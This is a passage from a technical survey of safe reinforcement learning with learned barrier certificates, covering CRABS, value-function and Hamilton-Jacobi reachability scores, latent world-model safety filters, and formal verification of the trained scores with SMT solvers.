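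Users can often define failure without causing it, for example as a pole tilting past a certain angle, but they usually cannot specify the states from which failure is unavoidable. Luo and Ma's method, Co-trained Barrier Certificate for Safe RL (CRABS), looks for these states in a dynamics model learned from safe data. It searches the model for certified states from which the policy would leave the certified set, and corrects the score or the policy before the machine reaches them. CRABS needs no equations of motion, but it does need an initial safe policy, which can be one that earns little reward. It then repeatedly collects data, refits the dynamics model, retrains the score for the current policy, and improves the policy while keeping it inside the certified set.

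The score is a barrier certificate for the current policy rather than a CBF, and it only has to meet the weak form of the invariance condition, with κ = 0.

### Two conditions by construction

The proof of safety also needs a certified start state s₀ and a negative score at every unsafe state. Luo and Ma build both into the formula for the score:

h(s) = 1 − softplus(f(s) − f(s₀)) − B(s), where softplus(x) = log(1 + eˣ).

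Here f is a neural network, and B is a hand-written penalty that is close to zero at ordinary safe states and above 1 at unsafe ones. Softplus is always positive, so an unsafe state has a negative score whatever the value of f. At the start state, the softplus term is log 2, about 0.69, so the score is about 0.31. A network of this form therefore cannot certify every state or reject every state.

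In the experiments, the limits apply to an angle or a position. The printed penalty is zero inside the limit and 100 times the relative excess outside it. Luo and Ma say that it equals 1 at the limit, but the formula gives 0 there and reaches 1 only one per cent beyond the limit. So with a limit of 1.5 radians, the network could certify angles between 1.5 and 1.515. Moving the limit in the formula inwards by one per cent would close this gap.

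### The worst certified state

For each state and action, the dynamics model returns a set of possible next states. Luo and Ma call the model calibrated if this set always contains the true next state. They define

U(s, a) = the largest value of −h(s′) over the predicted next states s′,

so that U ≤ 0 means that every predicted next state is certified. Training then adjusts the network to minimise

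C* = the largest value of U(s, π(s)) over all certified states s.

If C* is zero or less and the model is calibrated, the induction from the hand-written case applies, so the policy never leaves the certified set. Many harmless transitions can dilute one serious violation in the averaged penalty that PECTS uses, but not in a maximum.

The gradient of C* shows how training repairs a violation. One term raises the score of the worst predicted next state. If the worst certified state lies on the edge of the certified set, another term lowers that state's score, which moves the edge inwards. In the example of the car and the wall, if the edge includes the state 8 m from the wall at 6 m/s, even full braking from there ends in a crash. The crash state can never reach a score of zero, so the states just before it have to drop out of the certified set, then the states before those, until the edge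 at 6 m/s is at least 9 m from the wall. With the three-term loss, every safe label on the way to the wall counteracts this shift, whereas CRABS labels only the start state as safe.

Finding the worst state is a hard optimisation problem with many local maxima. CRABS keeps 10,000 candidate states and moves them with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm. At each step the algorithm proposes moving each candidate in the direction that increases U, plus random noise, then accepts or rejects the move so that candidates gather where U is large. The noise keeps the candidates spread over several maxima, whereas plain gradient ascent would tend to send many of them to the same one. Because one training step barely changes U, the candidates from the last training step are good starting points for the next. The search can miss a violation and, unlike a solver-based search for counterexamples,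 cannot prove that none is left.

The calibrated model is also an approximation. CRABS uses an ensemble of five networks, like the one in PETS, and treats only their five predicted means as possible next states. If the scores of these means are 0.3, 0.25, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.05, then U is 0.05 and the action fails the test. The true next state will almost never be exactly one of the five means. The argument therefore requires the lowest of the five scores to be no higher than the true next state's score, and nothing enforces this where all five networks make the same mistake. Luo and Ma call the construction a coarse approximation and describe calibration under a changing data distribution as an open problem.

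### Enlarging the certified set

A small certified set can satisfy all the conditions and still leave the policy no room to explore. CRABS therefore adds a penalty on the average of [ĥ(s) − h(s)]₊, where ĥ is the score from the previous round. If this term is zero everywhere, the new certified set contains the old one. The penalty's weight is only 0.001, so a violation found by the search can easily override it. The small weight is sensible because the penalty also discourages removing states that the previous round certified by mistake.

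The certified set also grows because more data bring the five predictions closer together, which makes it easier for all of them to fall inside the set. Luo and Ma plot this for a cart that earns reward by moving away from the centre of its track. Over the rounds, the certified set expands, the models make similar predictions over a wider region, and the policy learns to move left.

CRABS trades off validity against the size of the certified set in a single loss, whereas *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) handles them in two stages. Its algorithm first reduces slack variables, which measure how far the barrier conditions fail, until all are zero and the barrier function is valid. It then changes the objective to enlarging the certified set while keeping the conditions in force. If the first stage succeeds, the final function is also valid, but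 its certified set may be empty.

The direction in which the certified region grows matters as much as its size. CRABS is designed to certify only states near the trajectories of current and past policies, so that the network does not use its capacity on regions with low reward. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a safety score that evaluates the reward-seeking policy. On an inverted pendulum with a reward for moving the cart to the right, the safe set first expanded in that direction and only later approached the largest possible set.

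### Exploring with a safeguard

To collect data, CRABS draws 100 actions from a noisy version of the current policy and executes one that passes the test on U. If none passes, it executes the current policy's own action, which the score is supposed to certify. Either way, the next state is certified if the model and certificate are right. CRABS centres the noise on the current policy because a very different explorer would trigger the safeguard constantly and collect little new data.

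In both the August 2021 version and the conference version of Luo and Ma, the algorithm box for this step gives the test as U ≤ 1, but the induction requires U ≤ 0. Suppose a pole is 1.5 per cent beyond its limit, where the printed penalty B is 1.5, and the softplus term is 0.3. The score is then −0.8, so an action that leads there has U = 0.8 and would pass the printed test although the pole has fallen. The 1 is almost certainly a misprint, because Luo and Ma write in their appendix on policy training that exploration rejects every action with U > 0. It may be left over from a draft that used 1 − h in place of h, since a state is certified exactly when 1 − h is at most 1. Anyone implementing CRABS from the box should use 0 instead.

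The policy trains with soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that also rewards the policy for staying random. For any action with U > 0, CRABS replaces the estimated return with a large negative number, so the policy learns to propose fewer actions that the safeguard would override. CRABS then runs the same search for the worst certified states and adjusts the policy to reduce C*. Training therefore adjusts both the score and the policy to reduce C*, and a change to either can repair a violation. The loop printed in the paper does not check whether C* has reached zero before exploration resumes.

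### No violations on four small tasks

Luo and Ma tested CRABS on four simulated tasks. In all but Upright, the reward pulls the policy towards the safety limit.

| Task | System | What earns reward | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | Pendulum, 2 state variables | Keeping the pole vertical | Angle within ±1.5 rad |
| Tilt | Pendulum, 2 state variables | Holding the pole at about −0.41 rad, the largest tilt at which it can stay balanced | Angle within ±1.5 rad |
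| Move | Cart and pole, 4 state variables | Moving the cart away from the centre | Angle within ±0.2 rad, position within ±0.9 |
| Swing | Cart and pole, 4 state variables | Swinging the pole to large angles | Angle within ±1.5 rad, position within ±0.9 |

Luo and Ma compared CRABS with SAC, with CPO (one of the cost-limiting methods in the PECTS comparison), and with RecoveryRL and SQRL, which learn to estimate risk from earlier data. Each method ran four times per task. CRABS had no violations in any run, while every other method had many. On Swing, violations fell from several hundred to zero. CRABS also learned faster at first, although SAC ended with the highest reward on Move and Swing. When Luo and Ma raised SAC's penalty for a violation from 30 to 100 during tuning, SAC still had about 167 violations, and its total reward could stay below 2 after a million steps.

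The violation count starts only once the safe initial policy exists. Luo and Ma obtained that policy by running ordinary SAC for 100,000 steps, checking every 10,000 steps and taking the first safe version. The total excludes any failures during that run, as well as the failures in the 40,000 steps of data that RecoveryRL and SQRL received in advance. A real robot would need a starting policy from somewhere else, such as a simulator or a hand-written controller. The sample is also small. If runs are independent, four runs without a violation on a task are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with violations in up to about half of all runs on that task. Pooling all sixteen runs lowers that limit to about 17 per cent.

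Luo and Ma also replaced the learned score with one they had written by hand, and left the rest of CRABS unchanged. This variant earned little reward and had many violations. They suspect that the adversarial step hindered policy training, and that the safeguard sometimes had no action that stayed in the certified set. With a valid CBF and an accurate model, such an action always exists, so the comparison shows how poorly an invalid hand-written score performed, but we can't tell from it how a valid one would have done. Learning the score can take a lot of computation. A run of Swing took about 60 hours on one graphics card, 33 of them for training the score, whereas the other tasks took about 12 hours per run.

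In a footnote to the August 2021 version, Luo and Ma write that they do not aim for end-to-end formal guarantees. CRABS relies on non-convex min-max optimisation and on neural networks' uncertainty estimates, and worst-case guarantees are hard to obtain for either. "Zero violations" is therefore an experimental result, and the induction gives a reason to expect it.

### More state variables

Luo and Ma kept to small systems so that they could distinguish failing to learn a good dynamics model from failing to stay safe with one. In larger systems, they found it harder to learn a model that was accurate and calibrated, even on its training data. They suspect that scaling up will need better models or a method that tolerates more model error.

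*Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a student project by Chen and Flannery, gives weak evidence that the model is not the only obstacle. They ran CRABS on a double pendulum and a one-legged hopping robot, each with 11 observed variables. In their first few attempts, the policy lost its initial safe behaviour within a few rounds. On the hopper, the ensemble's predictions agreed closely in the region where the robot stayed, so Chen and Flannery suggested that something other than the model caused the failure. But networks can agree and all be wrong. The students had time for only a few complete runs and call the outcome inconclusive.

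Searching for violations also gets harder as the number of state variables grows. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) addresses a related difficulty for a Lyapunov function, which is that data from the current policy provide little information about the rest of the state space. Its method mixes those data with states drawn uniformly from the whole permitted region and with adversarial states, found by a few steps of gradient ascent on the violation. The uniform and adversarial samples do not depend on the policy, so they remain useful when training changes it. The paper's error bound shrinks roughly as N^(−1/(d + 2)), where N is the number of uniform samples and d is the number of state variables. Halving the bound therefore takes about 2^(d+2) times as many samples, which is 16 times for two variables and more than 16,000 times for twelve. The paper describes this as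 graceful degradation, which understates how quickly the required number of samples grows. Adversarial samples can help in practice, but the bound does not account for that.

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) lists the same sensitivity to sampling among the main limitations of learned certificates. With reinforcement learning, the result also depends on the distribution of start states and on the policy that collected the data. Concentrating a certificate around the policy's trajectories, as CRABS does, allows it to be trained with little compute, but the certificate then provides little information about states that a disturbance pushes the machine into.

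### Joint training after CRABS

Other work soon trained certificates and policies together in different ways. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022) used constrained reinforcement learning in *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy*. *Model-Free Safe Reinforcement Learning through Neural Barrier Certificate* drops the dynamics model and reduces barrier-condition violations on transitions the policy has actually made. This avoids model error, but Luo and Ma's objection applies again, because the learner can no longer predict a failure it has not experienced.

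In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for NN-controlled Systems with Neural Barrier Certificate Guidance*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2025) instead aim for a proof. They train a neural-network controller with reinforcement learning, enclose it in a polynomial approximation with bounded error, and use sums of squares to search for a barrier certificate for the resulting system. They stop if they find a valid certificate. If the candidate fails, they add it to the reward as a penalty and retrain the controller, so the failed candidate guides the next policy in a way that a pass-or-fail result could not. They report results on systems with up to 12 state variables, three times as many as in Luo and Ma's largest tasks.

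The two methods are not directly comparable, because the proof depends on known dynamics. In *NBCRL*, the code published by mxrush129, the user has to enter the equations of motion before training starts, and the example script stops if it hasn't succeeded after ten rounds of controller training. Failures during training don't matter there, because they happen only in a simulation of those equations. CRABS is meant for machines whose equations are unknown and whose failures during training do matter, but it offers no proof.

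Proof methods do not always need the trained policy. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) retrains a barrier function and a policy together on the counterexamples that a verifier finds. It leaves the policy out of the verification because the CBF condition does not require a policy that is valid at every state, and such a policy would need far more samples. In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) train with a loss that covers whole sets of states at once, so a loss of zero proves the certificate valid for the given dynamics.

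*Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* applies the main loop of CRABS to unknown dynamics with random transitions. It learns a policy and a barrier during exploration and replaces actions that would break the barrier condition. The user sets a permitted probability of failure, rather than aiming for zero violations as in CRABS, so the method can also be used on systems where no policy is certain to be safe. Its transition model uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two states are, which turns the search for a barrier into a linear program. The estimated barrier converges to the true one as data accumulate if the unknown dynamics belong to a particular class of functions.

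*BarrierFormer* (Chauhan and Garg, 2026) extends the check from one step to a whole predicted trajectory. A transformer reads recent observations and actions, and outputs both a correction to a simple goal-seeking controller and a prediction of the next state. The method feeds these predictions back into the transformer to produce a trajectory, then uses a learned score to check the invariance condition at every step. During training, an optimiser finds the smallest corrections that satisfy the condition along the trajectory, and the policy learns to imitate them. The optimiser uses the simulator's true dynamics, so "model-free" describes only the finished controller. In operation, no optimiser or filter corrects the policy.

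They look ahead because a controller can satisfy the barrier condition at every step and still reach a state where no allowed action is left. By their own definition, a valid CBF rules this out, but a learned one that is only approximately valid may not. In that case, a longer horizon gives the policy earlier warning of the error.

Joint training has critics. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* trains the dynamics model, the controller and the barrier in that order, freezing each before training the next. Engineers can therefore test each part against its own criterion, and a theorem describes how errors in the parts affect the combined controller. The objectives never compete, because safety is a constraint applied while the vehicle runs, not a term in a training loss. In CRABS, a C* that stays above zero could be caused by the score, the policy or the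 model, and all three change in every round. The drawback of freezing the dynamics model is that it cannot learn from regions that a better policy would make accessible, whereas CRABS expands its certified set through that learning.

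## Deriving the score from a value function

A collision sensor labels the car safe at 8 m and 6 m/s, although the car can no longer stop in time. A classifier that perfectly reproduces this label certifies an irrecoverable state, and the invariance penalty may be too weak to correct the mistake.

*How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (So et al., 2023) traces the problem to the choice of safe labels. If the labelled region includes irrecoverable states, no valid CBF can satisfy every term of the loss. If it leaves out many viable states, training may return a valid CBF with a needlessly small certified set. The largest region that works is the set of all viable states, but an engineer who had computed that set would already have a CBF.

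In reinforcement learning, a value function gives the expected sum of discounted future rewards from each state. If the reward depends only on safety, the value reflects whether failure lies ahead, given what the actuators can do. Subtracting a threshold from the learned value function then gives an admissibility score.

### A reward for staying safe

Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, worked this out for systems without randomness. The reward is 1 for each step that ends outside the unsafe states and 0 for a step that ends in one. Failure ends the episode, so no reward can follow it. Let γ be the discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Under the best policy, a viable state earns 1 at every step forever and is worth

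1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

An irrecoverable state has value (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ), where k is the number of rewards the best policy collects from it before failing, and an unsafe state has value 0.

If k never exceeds some number H, every irrecoverable state has a value of at most (1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ), which is less than the value of a viable state. For any threshold R above this bound and no higher than the value of a viable state, h(s) = V*(s) − R is a CBF, where V* is the value under the best policy. Unsafe and irrecoverable states score below zero, so every certified state is viable. From a viable state, some action leads to another viable state, and all viable states have the same value, so the score need not fall. The invariance condition therefore holds even with κ = 1, and the certified set contains every viable state.

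A trained network only approximates V*. The gap in V* between viable states and the irrecoverable states that last longest before failure is γᴴ/(1 − γ). If the network is within ε of V* at every state, and ε is less than half this gap, some threshold still separates viable from irrecoverable states. Tan and colleagues prove that the learned score is then also a CBF for a small enough κ. The learned score can drop by up to 2ε between two viable states, so κ can no longer be 1. With γ = 0.99 and the values they used in their experiments, R = 50 and κ = 0.9, the theorem allows an error of about 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 100.

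### Distant failures

With γ = 0.99, a state that is safe forever has a value of 100. A state that fails after 50 steps has a value of 39.5, which is easy to tell apart from 100, but one that fails after 500 steps has a value of 99.3. A network that is wrong by less than one per cent can therefore rank a state that leads to failure above a safe one. A robot that makes 50 decisions a second takes 500 steps in only ten seconds.

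Tan and colleagues call their bound on the error very permissive. This is true for H = 10, where their formula allows an error of about 45 (they print 47), but for H = 500 it allows only 0.33. The fixed threshold of 50 is also a problem, because even the exact value exceeds it when failure is 69 or more steps away. That may do little harm for a pole that falls over within a few dozen steps of becoming irrecoverable, but it would matter for a heavy vehicle with weak brakes.

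A higher discount factor separates the values again. With γ = 0.999, a viable state is worth 1,000 and one that fails after 500 steps is worth 394. But learning takes longer, because each sweep of exact value iteration, the basic method for computing V*, is only guaranteed to multiply the error by γ. Halving the error can take 69 sweeps at γ = 0.99 and 693 at γ = 0.999.

An alternative to a separate safety reward is to penalise failure in the task reward. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) gives conditions under which some finite penalty always makes the optimal task policy safe, and larger penalties do not harm optimality. However, the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute. The theorem also applies only to the optimal policy, and a learned policy may be far from optimal, as SAC's was when Luo and Ma raised its penalty.

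### Checking a learned value function

Tan and colleagues trained a deep Q-network, which estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, on the standard cart-pole task for two million steps. A state is unsafe if the cart is at least 2.4 units from the centre or the pole is tilted by at least 12 degrees. They tried two changes to the plain network: a sigmoid that keeps the value between 0 and 100, and an extra loss, which they call supervision, that pulls the value to 0 at sampled unsafe states. Ordinary training provides no data from beyond the edge of the unsafe region because episodes end at the first unsafe state.

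They measured each score in two ways. Validity is the share of sampled states at which the score violates neither CBF condition, and coverage is the share of states that it certifies. Uncertified states always count as valid, which inflates the validity of a score that certifies few states. The last column therefore divides the invalid share by the coverage, which gives the share of certified states at which the score violates a condition if both measures use the same sample.

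| Network | Reward of its policy (maximum 500) | Validity | Coverage | Certified states that break a condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 493 | 0.476 | 0.767 | 68% |
| Bounded output | 500 | 0.752 | 0.477 | 52% |
| Plain, with supervision | 465 | 0.603 | 0.595 | 67% |

A network can balance the pole almost perfectly while most of the states it certifies fail the test. A competent policy rarely goes near the limits, so its reward depends little on the values there. The network with both changes reached a validity of about 1, and starting training episodes from more varied states increased coverage.

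The learned values can also filter actions without a dynamics model, because Q estimates what follows each action. The filter passes a proposed action if Q(s, a) ≥ R and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q. Tan and colleagues used it to correct a policy that acts at random. The network with both changes was the best filter, but some episodes still ended in failure. They explain that this can happen because validity is measured on samples and is therefore only statistical evidence.

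In a second experiment, Tan and colleagues trained on recorded data from three simulated walking robots, Walker2d, Hopper and Ant, and again filtered random actions. On two of the three robots, data from a random policy gave longer safe episodes than expert data or a mixture. This makes sense, because the filter has to judge the states that random actions lead to, and an expert seldom visits them. It also means that someone has to collect failures, and they acknowledge that a score trained from scratch will probably need many. Luo and Ma object to learning safety from crashes for this reason.

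### The worst margin over the future

A sum of rewards is a roundabout way to represent safety, since a single bad moment is enough to fail. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which comes from optimal control, scores that moment directly. Let g(s) be a margin that is negative at unsafe states and zero or more elsewhere, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The value of a state is the lowest margin on the whole future trajectory, under the policy that makes this lowest margin as high as possible:

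V(s) = max over policies of the min over t ≥ 0 of g(sₜ).

For the car, with g = d, this gives the hand-written score, d − v²/4. For systems with disturbances, *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* also takes the worst case over the disturbances.

In discrete time the value satisfies the recursion

V(s) = min{g(s), max over a of V(s′)}.

Under this recursion, V never exceeds g, so every unsafe state gets a negative score. At every state, some action gives V(s′) ≥ V(s), so V is a CBF with κ = 1. Its certified set is the whole set of viable states. Nobody has to label irrecoverable states, because the recursion carries the low margin of a crash back to them through the physically possible actions. But the classical method solves for V on a grid, which So and colleagues consider impractical beyond about five state variables.

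A network trained on the recursion alone can also converge to a wrong answer. Any constant below the lowest margin satisfies it, for example, and certifies nothing. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, introduced the discounted version that most later work uses:

V(s) = (1 − γ)·g(s) + γ·min{g(s), max over a of V(s′)}.

Updating with this equation is a contraction, meaning it brings any two candidate functions closer together. The equation therefore has exactly one solution, and repeated updates converge to it. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues obtained a contraction from a different discounted problem in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*.

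The discounted solution is no longer the reachability value. It mixes present and future margins, so a large margin now can outweigh a later crash. Suppose the car makes ten decisions a second and d becomes negative past the wall. At 8 m and 6 m/s, the true value is −1, but the exact discounted value is −0.12 with γ = 0.99 and +0.65 with γ = 0.98. A discount factor of 0.98 therefore reproduces the collision sensor's mistake even without learning error. If the margin is 1 before a failure and −1 from then on, the value k steps before the failure is 1 − 2γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, this is positive 69 or more steps before the failure, the same horizon as with the threshold of 50 in the cart-pole experiment.

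*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) applies a discounted equation to cars and states that its solution converges to the original one as γ approaches 1. The bias remains at any fixed γ. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, therefore describes the usual discounted solution as a good approximation, not an exact reachability value.

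El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, remove this bias by multiplying the margin at time t by a positive factor that shrinks with t, so discounting cannot turn a negative margin positive. They prove that the corresponding Bellman update is a contraction whose fixed point is this value. Their proofs are for reaching a target, but they note that the same arguments apply to avoiding failure.

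Distant failures are hard to learn even when the value function has the correct sign. In the avoidance version with an infinite horizon and a bounded margin, every viable state has value 0, and a state that fails after 500 steps with margin −1 has value −0.0066 at γ = 0.99. An error of 0.01 in the learned value can make that state appear viable. The value is also flat over the viable states, so its gradient gives a filter no guidance there. A finite horizon allows positive values but leaves out failures that occur beyond it.

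*Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the minimum over time with a running cost that adds up along the trajectory, as rewards do, and recovers the same reachable set from the sign of the total. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary bellman operator* (2024) drops the artificial discount and learns a binary value for whether failure is inevitable. Without a discount, this kind of recursion also has false solutions, such as labeling every state as bound to fail, so the training method has to rule them out by other means.

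### Following one policy instead of the best one

Finding the best action at every state is the hard part of reachability. To avoid it, So and colleagues evaluate a policy they already have. Let V^π(s) be the lowest margin the system meets when it starts at s and follows the policy π forever. (They use the opposite sign, so they take the maximum over the future.) V^π is a CBF for any π. It cannot exceed the present margin, so it is negative at unsafe states. It also cannot fall while the system follows π, because the future from s′ is part of the future from s, so π's action satisfies the invariance condition.

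Here π serves as the evasive manoeuvre of the hand-designed method. A filter built on V^π lets another policy act freely as long as π could still keep the system safe. If V^π is exact, the filtered controller is safe from at least every state from which π is safe. A poor π makes the certified set small, but it cannot add irrecoverable states to that set, because V^π never exceeds the value under the best policy.

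Training needs only simulated runs of π. Each run supplies a start state, the lowest margin over a period T, and the end state. The network learns to predict, at the start state, the lower of that margin and its own value for the end state. So and colleagues preferred this regression to full reinforcement learning, which can be less stable and require more computation. They then improve π by treating the filtered controller as the new policy, evaluating it, and repeating. On a point mass with limited acceleration, two rounds were enough for the certified set to cover almost all viable states.

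Constant solutions are a problem here too, so training starts with a small discount rate and reduces it to zero. While the rate is positive, the solution need not be a CBF.

The point mass also shows how a formula can fail when actuators are limited. Let p be its position, which must stay at zero or above, and v its velocity, and let its largest acceleration be 1. One standard construction for such systems gives h = v + c·p, where the designer chooses the constant c. With c = 1, it certifies the state p = 3, v = −3, where the mass has 3 units of room but needs 4.5 to stop. Every positive c fails in this way at some distance, as So and colleagues point out, while c = 0 forbids any movement towards the limit. Rollouts of π respect the acceleration limit automatically.

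So and colleagues compared their method with two label- or boundary-based neural barriers, a hand-written candidate and two optimisation methods. On the point mass, only their method was both as safe and as permissive as possible. On a simulated F-16 with 16 state variables, where the policy being filtered commanded a dive into the ground, it recovered a much larger part of the safe region than the other methods did. For two quadcopters that had to avoid a moving obstacle without losing contact with each other, two rounds of policy improvement left 90 per cent fewer unsafe states than the next best method. Two real drones then avoided a walking robot. The method requires an accurate dynamics model, and they stress that the trained network carries no guarantee without verification. A solver would have to check it, as with any other score.

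### Labels and values on the same data

Label-based training needs a set of states that someone can confirm are safe. Value-based training instead uses a margin and trajectories that show what happens next, so it needs data on how the system approaches failure. *V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on recorded data, without a simulator for training.

Tayal and colleagues fit a network to the discounted recursion. The best action at a state may be missing from a fixed log, and averaging over the recorded actions gives the value of the policy that collected the data. They therefore use an expectile loss, which weights errors in one direction more heavily. Suppose half of the recorded actions at a state lead to a value of 1 and half to −1. The average is 0, but if the loss weights underestimates nine times as heavily as overestimates, the best prediction is 0.8.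 This moves the score towards the value of the best recorded action without evaluating unrecorded ones. If the same action led to both outcomes by chance, however, 0.8 would be much too optimistic, because the loss favours high values whether they result from better actions or from chance. The idealised argument for favouring the best outcomes assumes deterministic dynamics.

The first test was a simulated car with three state variables that had to steer around an obstacle. A policy that imitated the recorded driver was safe in 48.9 per cent of episodes. Adding a filter trained by the method of Robey and colleagues raised this to 92.5 per cent. Two later barriers that also learn from demonstrations reached 92.9 and 93.6 per cent, and the value-based score reached 98.3. The value-based score also had a larger safe set, covering 92.6 per cent of the volume against 81.9 for the method of Robey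 and colleagues. On this task, looking ahead reduced both crashes and conservatism. The safer of the two later barriers covered almost as much volume, 90.9 per cent, but had almost four times as many unsafe episodes as the value-based score.

The filter still needs a dynamics model to choose its corrections, and Tayal and colleagues fit one to the same log. With the true dynamics, the safe share rose to 99.5 per cent. When they also trained the score through the learned model, the safe share fell to 94.6 per cent, so they train the score without the model. On five simulated locomotion tasks with a speed limit, their method had the fewest violations. They describe the result as a useful candidate, not a formally verified certificate.

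Better labels alone would not solve every problem. In *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning*, Ravula and Ramesh (2026) apply the three-term loss to a compressed description of a robot arm's joint angles. Their planner works with positions and not speeds, so momentum cannot carry the arm from a collision-free configuration into a collision, and the collision labels are essentially correct. With one fixed obstacle, 75.6 per cent of plans succeeded, 12 percentage points more than with the best of 35 tuned classifiers. With random obstacles, only 33.0 per cent succeeded. They attribute the drop to training on transitions from a planner that ignored obstacles, because the corrected planner visited different states. A value function learned from one policy's data could fail in the same way.

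### Scores from camera images

Some failures are hard to define as a region of positions and speeds but easy to recognise in an image. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) applies reachability to such failures using a world model, a network that compresses images into a latent state (a list of numbers) and predicts how actions change it. A classifier marks which latent states are failures, and reinforcement learning estimates the reachability value on trajectories generated by the world model. The labels only need to identify failure itself, and the value function learns which states lead to it. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user choose the failure after training by supplying an image. It trains with many images as possible constraints and treats latent states as failures if they are similar enough to the chosen image's latent state.

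A value that identifies unsafe states correctly can still be a poor CBF. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) gives two reasons. First, a classifier's output, used as the margin, saturates. It is nearly constant on each side of the boundary and jumps between them, and the value function has the same jump, so a filter that relies on the gradient gets almost no warning before the boundary. The paper proves that the bound on the value's slope grows in proportion to the margin's slope, so a smooth score needs a smooth margin. Second, if the training data come only from the policy that avoids failure, the value estimates are inaccurate for the actions that the task policy proposes, which are the ones the filter has to evaluate. The results with random and expert data on the walking robots are consistent with this.

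The latent state may also lack the information the score needs to distinguish viable situations from irrecoverable ones. World models learn to predict their own next latent state, and *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) cites a proof that an encoder can do this perfectly while discarding every unstable part of the system. If a viable situation and an irrecoverable one produce the same latent state, any score must certify both or reject both. Earlier work cited in the paper keeps the true system safe by adding a margin proportional to the error of the latent dynamics, which shrinks the certified set. The paper measures how much of this conservatism the latent state forces on a filter. It compares designs that add a classifier or a projection to an already trained world model with one that uses the safety labels while training the world model, so that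 they can influence what the encoder keeps.

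## Proving the trained score correct with a solver

Training checks a score at finitely many states, whether the score comes from labels, a search for violations or a value function. Researchers in formal verification therefore treat a trained network as a candidate until a program has proved that it meets its conditions at every state. In *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020) trained a controller and a barrier function together on an easy problem, keeping a constant-speed car on a straight line. The loss fell to zero on a training grid of 65,536 states, but the pair failed the formal check. A second pair, trained to meet the invariance condition with a margin of 0.01, passed.

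### Covering the state space with a grid

A grid alone can give a proof if the margin is large enough. Let the residual at a certified state be r(s) = h(s′) − κ·h(s), where s′ is the next state under the policy. The invariance condition holds wherever r is zero or more. Suppose that r is at least 0.1 at every sample and has a Lipschitz constant of 10. By the covering argument that Robey and colleagues used for labelled samples, the condition must then hold within 0.01 of each sample.

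If distance means the largest difference in any one coordinate, each sample covers a cube with sides of 0.02, and grid points 0.02 apart cover everything. A unit square then needs 50 points per axis, or 2,500 in total. Four dimensions need 6.25 million points, and twelve need about 2.4 × 10²⁰. A computer that checks a billion states per second would need about 7,700 years for the twelve-dimensional grid. With ordinary straight-line distance, the corners of each cube are further from its centre, so the grid must be finer, and the twelve-dimensional count rises above 7 × 10²⁶.

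Doubling the margin without making the network steeper halves the number of points per axis. The twelve-dimensional grid would then have about 6 × 10¹⁶ points, and checking them would still take almost two years. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* includes a method of this kind as a baseline. The baseline used a million samples on a predator-prey model with two state variables and ran out of memory at 50 variables.

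A uniform grid wastes computation because it applies the steepest slope found anywhere to every region, and it samples just as densely where the residual is large as where it is almost zero. Most verifiers save work by computing a separate bound for each region and dividing only the regions where that bound is too weak.

### What the solver looks for

A verifier searches for a counterexample, which is a certified state that is unsafe or breaks the invariance condition (for a CBF, under every available action). If the verifier proves no such state exists, the score is valid.

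The search has to include the equations of motion as well as the network. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a certified drug-delivery system, points out that tools that verify a network in isolation cannot prove that the controlled system stays safe over time. Giving the verifier a separate copy of the policy network for every time step would soon make the problem too large. A barrier function avoids this because induction from one step to the next covers all later steps.

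In continuous time, Zhao and colleagues require ḣ to be strictly positive wherever h = 0. The separate condition on the gradient is then unnecessary, because ḣ would be zero wherever the gradient is zero.

### Solvers and bounds

Zhao and colleagues used iSAT3, a solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT). An SMT solver takes a logical formula containing arithmetic and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. For nonlinear formulas, iSAT3 computes lower and upper bounds on each expression within a box of states. It discards the box if the formula cannot be true there, and otherwise splits it into smaller boxes. If no boxes remain, no counterexample exists.

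Another solver, dReal, either proves that the formula has no solution or returns "δ-sat", which means a solution exists if the inequalities are loosened by a small amount δ. The apparent counterexample may therefore be a false alarm.

Interval bounds become looser as they pass through a network. For example, the score h(x) = 1 − [x]₊ − [−x]₊ is 1 − |x| written with two ReLU neurons, each of which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. For x between −0.5 and 0.5, each neuron outputs a value between 0 and 0.5. The true minimum of h is 0.5, but interval arithmetic gives only h ≥ 0 because it allows both neurons to reach their maximum at once.

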